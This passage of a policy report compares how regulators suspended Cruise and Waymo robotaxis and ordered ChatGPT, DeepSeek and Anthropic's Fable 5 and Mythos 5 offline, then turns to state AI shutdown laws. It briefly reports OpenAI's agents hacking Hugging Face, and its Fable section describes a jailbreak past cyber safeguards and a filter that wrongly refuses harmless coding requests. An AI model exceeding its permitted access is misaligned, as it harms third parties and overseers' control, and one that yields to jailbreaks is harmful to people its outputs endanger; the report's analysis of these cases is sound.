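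NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers driverless cars and some driver-assistance features. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* sets out the main conditions under which a company must report a crash. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand, and the crash must have killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, lengthened the deadline for reporting such crashes to five days. An earlier version was due to expire in April 2026, but in a filing that year NHTSA still treated the third amended order as current.

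Federal recall law adds a duty to correct defects. Under section 30118 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners. Section 30119 governs the notices, and section 30120 requires a free repair, a replacement or a refund. NHTSA can also find a defect itself and order a recall, but it must first let the manufacturer argue its case. The repair can be a software update, as it was in Tesla's Autosteer recall. These sections don't generally require owners to stop driving while they wait for a repair.

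California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can act much faster. Companies need its permits to test or deploy driverless cars in the state, and it has discretion to suspend or revoke them. It can do so immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and a suspension has no set length, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

### Cruise: 22 days from crash to suspension

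On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Cruise later explained that the car then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

| Date | Days since the crash | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | 0 | The car hits and drags the pedestrian |
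| 3 October | 1 | Cruise meets the DMV; its first report to NHTSA is due |
| 13 October | 11 | The DMV receives the full video |
| 24 October | 22 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October | 24 | Cruise stops driverless operations nationwide |
| Early November | About 36 | Cruise recalls all 950 of its cars to update their software |
| 30 September 2024 | 364 | NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty |
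| November 2024 | About 409 | Cruise agrees to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge |

Cruise and the California DMV disagree about what Cruise disclosed at their meeting on 3 October. In its suspension order, the DMV found that Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement, in which it dragged the woman. The DMV learned of this movement from another government agency and then asked for the complete footage. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

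Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found a partial explanation. Cruise meant to play the whole video at each of its meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes stopped it. Its staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", according to the firm's report, quoted in Fortune (2024). An official whose video froze before the dragging could not have known what was missing.

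The written reports to NHTSA, the federal regulator, were incomplete too. Two of them left out the dragging, according to the agency. The order then in force required reports within 24 hours, about as short a deadline as is reasonable, but the short deadline was of little use when a report omitted the most important fact about the crash.

The DMV spent 11 of the 22 days before the suspension without the full video and the other 11 assessing the case and deciding what to do. Carrying out the suspension took almost no time. Cruise learned of the order at 10:30 on the morning of 24 October and said it would stop its driverless cars in San Francisco, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. If the DMV had seen everything on 3 October and still needed 11 days to decide, it would have suspended the permits around 14 October.

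That estimate assumes that an honest report would have led to a suspension. The DMV's order treated the omission itself as a danger to the public, because it hindered the department's evaluation of the cars. If the company had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might have responded more mildly, for example by demanding a software fix. So it's hard to say how much the DMV was responding to the car's behavior and how much to the omission.

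Cruise could have stopped its fleet sooner than any regulator could. It planned to show the full video on 3 October, so it already had the evidence, but neither the Standing General Order nor recall law required it to park its cars while it investigated. The DMV's order applied only in California, and Cruise kept operating in other states for two more days, then paused there voluntarily. The recall came after the driverless fleet had stopped, so it didn't shorten anyone's exposure to the cars, but it meant they would have different software if they returned.

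Cruise was penalized about a year after the crash. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, it agreed to the $1.5 million penalty and stated that it had found four crash reports that needed more detail about what its cars had done. It also had to file regular reports and meet the agency quarterly. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel had written that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But in November, according to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and entered a three-year agreement under which prosecutors deferred the charge.

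The suspension hurt Cruise much more than these fines did. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Waymo, by contrast, has usually repaired its cars before filing a recall. Its first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 12 January, a month before it announced the recall. In May 2025, it recalled about 1,200 cars that could drive into gates and chains, roughly five months after installing the fix.

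The school bus case followed the same order, but with less success. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. With that release, cars stopped for a bus, but the software wrongly classified them as blocking it or another vehicle with priority, and they drove on.

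- On 22 September, a Waymo car passed a school bus in the first known incident.
- On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation.
- On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November, it installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars.
- On 2 December, it decided to conduct a recall, after comparing its cars with human drivers who illegally pass school buses.

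The fix took 56 days from the first known incident. Waymo spent 38 days noticing the pattern, finding the cause and deciding to act, and another 18 testing and installing the software. The company knew of no collisions, but police issued 12 citations for this behavior between 25 September and 14 November.

The fault appeared with a particular release, so going back to the previous version might have ended it sooner, unless that would have brought back other faults. Waymo could also have kept its cars away from schools at certain hours. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district asked for this after counting 19 incidents. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since installation began that day and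 took almost two weeks. The recall did not take any cars off the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

The federal duty to report crashes was of little help, because passing a school bus isn't a crash. NHTSA began its investigation after a media report about the incident on 22 September. Waymo chose its fix 13 days after the investigation opened, but its engineers were already examining the problem that month, so the timing doesn't show whether federal pressure sped up their work.

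The update did not end the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update. Counting to 14 January, the hazard lasted at least 114 days. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). On 9 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

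If California or Texas had suspended Waymo's whole service in September 2025, no driverless Waymo would have passed a school bus there. But many passengers would have taken ordinary cars instead, and Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, a full suspension could have caused more injuries than it prevented. A restriction during school hours would have avoided most of that harm.

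### Flooded roads and freeway construction

Waymo used partial restrictions of this kind in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car on a 40-mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but drove on. That same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather controls to keep them off faster roads in places and conditions with a high risk of flooding. It decided on a recall four days later. The restriction reduced the danger immediately, although Waymo still had no final fix when it filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

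Waymo had more difficulty with freeway construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

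This second restriction lasted 37 days. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, notified NHTSA on 12 June and began updating its software on 16 June. It started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

The cars then entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, shown in a widely shared video, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

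The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the main incident the DMV cited, in which three cars entered a closed section near Burlingame, to 5 November. It may instead be the group of three that the recall documents list for 9 November. The order therefore came at most six days after the main incident, compared with 22 days in the Cruise case.

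Earlier enforcement probably helped the DMV act quickly. It had already dealt with the construction zone incidents in May, so it knew the fault and could see that the previous correction had failed. Acting quickly also carried less risk because Waymo could keep serving ordinary streets. The November incidents are weak evidence about the value of mandatory reports, since there is no public account of how the DMV first heard of them.

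The public learned of the restriction only on 17 November. By then, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Cruise had likewise extended its stop beyond California. Both companies may have feared similar action from other regulators, or accepted that the same software was unsafe elsewhere.

Waymo filed a recall on 19 November but is still developing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

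| Hazard | First known incident | First stop or restriction | Days until then | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: dragging a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | 24 October, by the DMV | 22 | Recall in November 2023, after the stop |
| Waymo: school buses | 22 September 2025 | None | – | Installed by 17 November 2025, but incidents continued |
| Waymo: flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April, by Waymo | 0 | In development in May 2026 |
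| Waymo: construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Late April, by Waymo | 9 or more | Installed by 29 June 2026, but similar incidents followed |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 11 November, by the DMV | Up to 41 | In development |

Waymo's own restrictions were the quickest, probably because it could see the data from its cars and didn't have to persuade anyone else. It was less reliable at judging when the danger had passed. It returned to freeways in June believing that the new software worked, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. In November the DMV took over that decision. Its restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and the DMV has given no end date.

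The table doesn't show that a duty to suspend works better than a duty to report. It covers only two companies, and the worst case differs from the others in almost every respect. Cruise's car seriously injured someone and the company concealed part of what happened, while Waymo reported no injuries from any of these four hazards. The DMV might have stopped Waymo just as completely after a similar crash. There are also few other companies to study. According to a paper by the California Assembly, Waymo is the only driverless car company with a deployment permit, and Cruise is the only one to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

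Driverless taxis are also unusually easy to correct. Waymo owns every car it recalled, so it could update or restrict them all itself. The makers of treadmills and breathing machines first had to find their customers, as would a developer whose model runs on other people's computers.

### California's 2026 rules

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, after a year of consultation and revision. The rules require companies to report more and give the DMV more options for responding.

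Besides collisions, companies must now report certain system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Since 1 July, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV can also send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" demanding details of violations or risky behavior. The state could therefore learn from a police notice that a car had illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone, which the federal order would not require the company to report.

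The rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, its speed and the weather in which its cars may operate, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The DMV had done something similar informally in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a series of crashes and Cruise agreed. A formal power matters more when a company refuses such a request. It may also lead to earlier action, because officials who are unsure about a hazard can limit the cars' exposure to it without closing the whole service. But officials may restrict too little. Halving Cruise's fleet did not prevent the crash in October.

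Emergency officials also gained the power to tell companies to keep driverless vehicles out of a particular area. A company that doesn't comply risks having its permit restricted or suspended. No one has to find a defect first, because a car that is working properly can still block a fire engine.

Before deployment, companies must test with a safety driver and then without one. Automotive Fleet gives the minimum for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. These steps could catch some faults before the public encounters them, but testing before the first permit could not have caught the school bus fault, which came from an update to cars already in service.

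The rules also allow heavy driverless trucks on California's roads. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, are challenging the truck rules in court, arguing that the DMV's process was so flawed that they must be repealed. The union also notes that these trucks can weigh up to 16 times as much as Waymo's cars. A truck that entered a construction zone at speed could kill several workers at once, so a delay like the 41 days that may have passed before the DMV restricted Waymo this autumn would be much harder to defend.

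## What happened when governments ordered AI services offline?

California could take Waymo off the freeways because driverless car companies need a state permit. Chatbots require no such permit, so officials who wanted one offline had to use laws written for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT in March 2023 and against DeepSeek in January 2025. In June 2026, the US government used export control law against two Anthropic models.

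### Reporting and suspension under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains both a duty to report and a power to order suspension, but neither automatically triggers the other. Under Article 33, the organization responsible for leaked, stolen or lost personal data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It may send the details in stages, and it doesn't have to stop the service that leaked the data.

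Article 58(2)(f) lets the authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot processes whatever its users type, so a ban on processing their data effectively closes the service. The power is discretionary, and the authority can use it without a breach notification or proof that anyone has been hurt.

### ChatGPT: ten days from leak to order

On 20 March 2023, a bug exposed data from some ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI took the chatbot offline that day to fix it. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

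According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority's president issued the order alone under a rule for urgent cases, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. Critics complained that the order didn't explain why the matter couldn't wait for the board to meet.

The authority's final decision on OpenAI, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), lists not only the leak but also inaccurate information about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI intended the service for users over 13. The duty to report breaches under Article 33 did not cover those other two problems. If OpenAI learned of the leak on 20 March, its 72 hours to report it ran out a week before the order. The order came too late to protect anyone from the leak, but it stopped the continuing collection of data from people in Italy.

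OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, while users in the rest of the EU, where the same regulation applies, kept their access. The order covered people located in Italy, whatever their citizenship. OpenAI could carry it out quickly and fairly precisely because a company can estimate users' locations from their internet addresses. Users could get around the block with software that disguises their location.

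On 11 April, the authority gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet conditions for lifting the order, according to a press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. The conditions covered the information OpenAI gave people, the rights of users and non-users, and its legal basis for processing their data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, four weeks after the block. It had until September to introduce full age checks, so the service returned before the company had dealt with every concern.

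In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had not notified it of a data breach in March 2023. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after Italians regained access to ChatGPT.

### DeepSeek: two days from question to order

The authority moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China, according to Garante Privacy's press release *IA*. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

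On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority found that the DeepSeek app was no longer available, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*). The authority called this limitation definitive, although it had not finished its investigation.

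The authority's evidence consisted mainly of the companies' reply and their published privacy policy. The policy was available only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and stated that the companies kept the data in China. The companies had also failed to appoint a representative in the EU. An official could establish all of this from documents, much as an official enforcing the AI Act could spot a missing registration without testing the system. The authority seems to have worked in a hurry, since its order dates the privacy policy to December 2025, ten months after the order itself.

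The authority addressed the order to the two companies, not to internet providers, which could have blocked the website. It warned of fines and a criminal penalty, and the companies could appeal to an Italian court. But the threat of penalties has less effect on companies based in Beijing and Hangzhou that deny the law applies to them. OpenAI had good reason to negotiate because it wanted to keep its Italian users, whereas DeepSeek's owners had told the authority they did not want the Italian market.

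### From a voluntary framework to an export order

In June 2026, the US government imposed a license requirement on one company within ten days of disclaiming a licensing system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, rejected "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm commentary, quotes the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

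Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

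Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

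An earlier policy might have given officials such information more regularly. The Biden administration had set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of tests in which experts try to make powerful models misbehave. The Trump administration discarded it in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. However, the scheme covered developers' own tests, so it might not have included a finding that another company's researchers made within two days of release.

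| Date (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and demand that it take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export-control letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 26 June | The government lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 |
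| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

### How long did Anthropic have to comply?

Most accounts mention a 90-minute deadline but differ on when the 90 minutes began. The Decoder, a technology news site, counts from the letter. That would have put the deadline at about 6:50 pm, three hours before the models went offline.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) places the 90 minutes earlier, in the 1 pm phone call. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials on the call cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. Administration officials said they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

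News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a license before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person. The quoted sentence contains no grace period, and Anthropic later wrote that the order "took effect immediately".

Officials phoned Anthropic with a demand and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The company had no extra time once the letter arrived, and it took four to five hours to switch the models off.

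### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter required a license to make the models available to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

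OpenAI had only needed to know which country its users were in. Anthropic needed to know its own users' citizenship and, for those living in the United States, whether they were permanent residents. An internet address reveals neither, because a user in Ohio may be Canadian and a user in Paris may be American. Business customers made this harder, because one company account can serve employees of many nationalities. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the letter threatened criminal penalties.

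Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since the shutdown made the disruption caused by the order obvious to every customer. But Anthropic could hardly have built a nationality check for hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening.

If the American version of our hospital had run its triage software on Fable 5, the hospital would have lost the software that night, even though nobody had found a fault in how the software ranked patients. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the software company could have switched to one of them, but it would have had to test the replacement before nurses relied on it. Allied governments also lost a tool they were using to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security quotes Bruno Retailleau,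 a former French interior minister, on the danger of being "a nation that can be unplugged overnight".

### The government's case

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but it gave Anthropic no technical details. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller public explanation. He said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. White House officials called the export controls a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

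Anthropic's refusal seems to have mattered a great deal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". California's DMV reasoned similarly about Cruise, which it suspended partly for incomplete disclosure. A regulator that doubts a company's judgment has less reason to let the company keep a product running during an investigation into a fault.

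Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as vindicating the Pentagon's position.

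In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses models. Yet Anthropic says the center's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the government has not published an assessment that would show whether they are.

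### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps.

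An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. The same gap could indeed do more damage in a more capable model, and Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, several less capable models could find the vulnerabilities described by Amazon's researchers. The researchers had also used Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. More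 than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion and completed much of the testing in the two weeks after the order. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards of an unusually capable model, but they could not be sure what else the method would make the model do. That uncertainty could justify a short pause for testing. It less clearly justified keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks if other public models could do the same things.

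In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for something similar two days before the shutdown.

### Lifting the controls

Mythos 5, the less protected model, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that a group of trusted partners could use it without a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption included foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but did not extend to Fable. This makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, because officials could approve a list of organizations but not every member of the public who used Fable.

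Approving organizations by name also avoided the nationality problem, because an approved company no longer had to separate its Canadian engineers from its American ones. With a similar list on 12 June, critical infrastructure operators might not have gone two weeks without the model.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

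In return for the release, Anthropic committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and inform it of malicious activity. The power to order suspension therefore led to a new reporting commitment, but for one company only. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. His letter did not define either condition or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

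Members of Congress from both parties had asked for such rules while the models were still offline. In a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four representatives asked what evidence the department had used, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would govern the models' return. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. Italy's authority, by comparison, had published its conditions for ChatGPT's return and a deadline within 12 days of its order.

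### Did export control law allow the order?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular company without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority for the Anthropic letter plausible, because export rules cover intangible technology as well as physical goods. That authority depends largely on exactly what the government was controlling.

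- A model's weights are the clearest case, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But Fable's weights stayed on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect certain foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- A model's answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. To justify banning all access on this basis, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.
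- Access to the running model is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software.

Rozenshtein's main complaint is that the order lacked standards. He calls it a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed facts, and argues that Congress should create a proper framework if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

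*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, casts more doubt on the authority itself. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, source code or design. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

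The department could reply that a determined user can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The possibility of copying a model through its answers probably shouldn't make those answers a controlled release either.

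The letter's two legal grounds raise further difficulties. One is a regulation on military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to an export control expert quoted by Reuters, the department had never used this power. Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote access to cloud software as something other than an export. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

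No court ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department can therefore try the same approach again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary framework.

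### Speed, evidence and precision

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Data leak | Authority's request for information | Report to the government of a jailbreak |
| Time until the order | 10 days | 2 days | About 1 day |
| Who had to lose access | People in Italy | People in Italy | Foreign nationals everywhere |
| Who lost access | People in Italy | App users in Italy, before the order | Everyone |
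| When access returned | After 4 weeks | No date set in the order | After 19 days |

These orders came much sooner than the 72 days in the AI Act example, mainly because officials postponed most of the assessment until after the services stopped. Italy's authority was still investigating OpenAI when ChatGPT returned, and Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's report while Fable was offline. Acting first shortens exposure to a real hazard, but if the hazard turns out to be small, users lose the service during the assessment for little benefit.

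None of the orders depended on a mandatory incident report. OpenAI's leak was public, DeepSeek's privacy policy was online, and Amazon volunteered its finding. All three concerned famous products that officials were already watching. Without a reporting duty, an authority would be less likely to hear about a fault in a hospital's triage software.

Outsiders could check much of Italy's evidence against DeepSeek because the order listed each alleged violation and the privacy policy was public. That evidence established violations of data protection law but did not show how much harm people were likely to suffer. The US government made a claim about danger, which is closer to what a safety regulator needs to know, but on the day of the shutdown it gave neither the company nor the public enough information to test that claim.

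The law behind each order also determined whom it covered. The ChatGPT order applied by location, which worked reasonably well because OpenAI could detect where users were. The Fable order used nationality instead, which worked badly and was a poor match for the hazard. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly, a Canadian nurse would have lost access while an American hacker kept it. An order to disable Fable's cybersecurity functions until Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak would have more closely targeted the danger the government described, and it would have applied to the hacker too. Some US bills would create shutdown powers written specifically for AI, which could at least define the hazard directly.

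## What do US state AI laws require, and what would the pending bills add?

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws on frontier models, the states' term for the most capable ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says these laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California began reconsidering a shutdown power, but it hasn't enacted one.

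### The shutdown bill that California vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and switching off every copy and modified version the developer controlled. A developer that published its model's weights would not control the copies other people downloaded, so it could comply while those copies kept running. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

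The press called this requirement a kill switch, but the bill left developers to set the conditions for a shutdown in safety plans they wrote themselves.

A separate ban came closer to a duty to suspend. A developer could not use a model or make it publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The ban didn't apply to training or reasonable evaluation.

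The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and to hire independent auditors every year. If a violation hurt someone or imminently threatened public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which is $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. The maximum tripled for repeat violations.

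Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting, and could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models. In his veto message, he also rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California State Assembly, 2025). Eight members of Congress from California had written to him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the local news site Mission Local.

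Newsom had a point about size. Our hospital's triage software could contribute to a patient's death even though it is far smaller than a frontier model. But that is a reason to cover more systems, and the law he signed a year later also selects models by the computing power used to train them.

### What developers must report under SB 53

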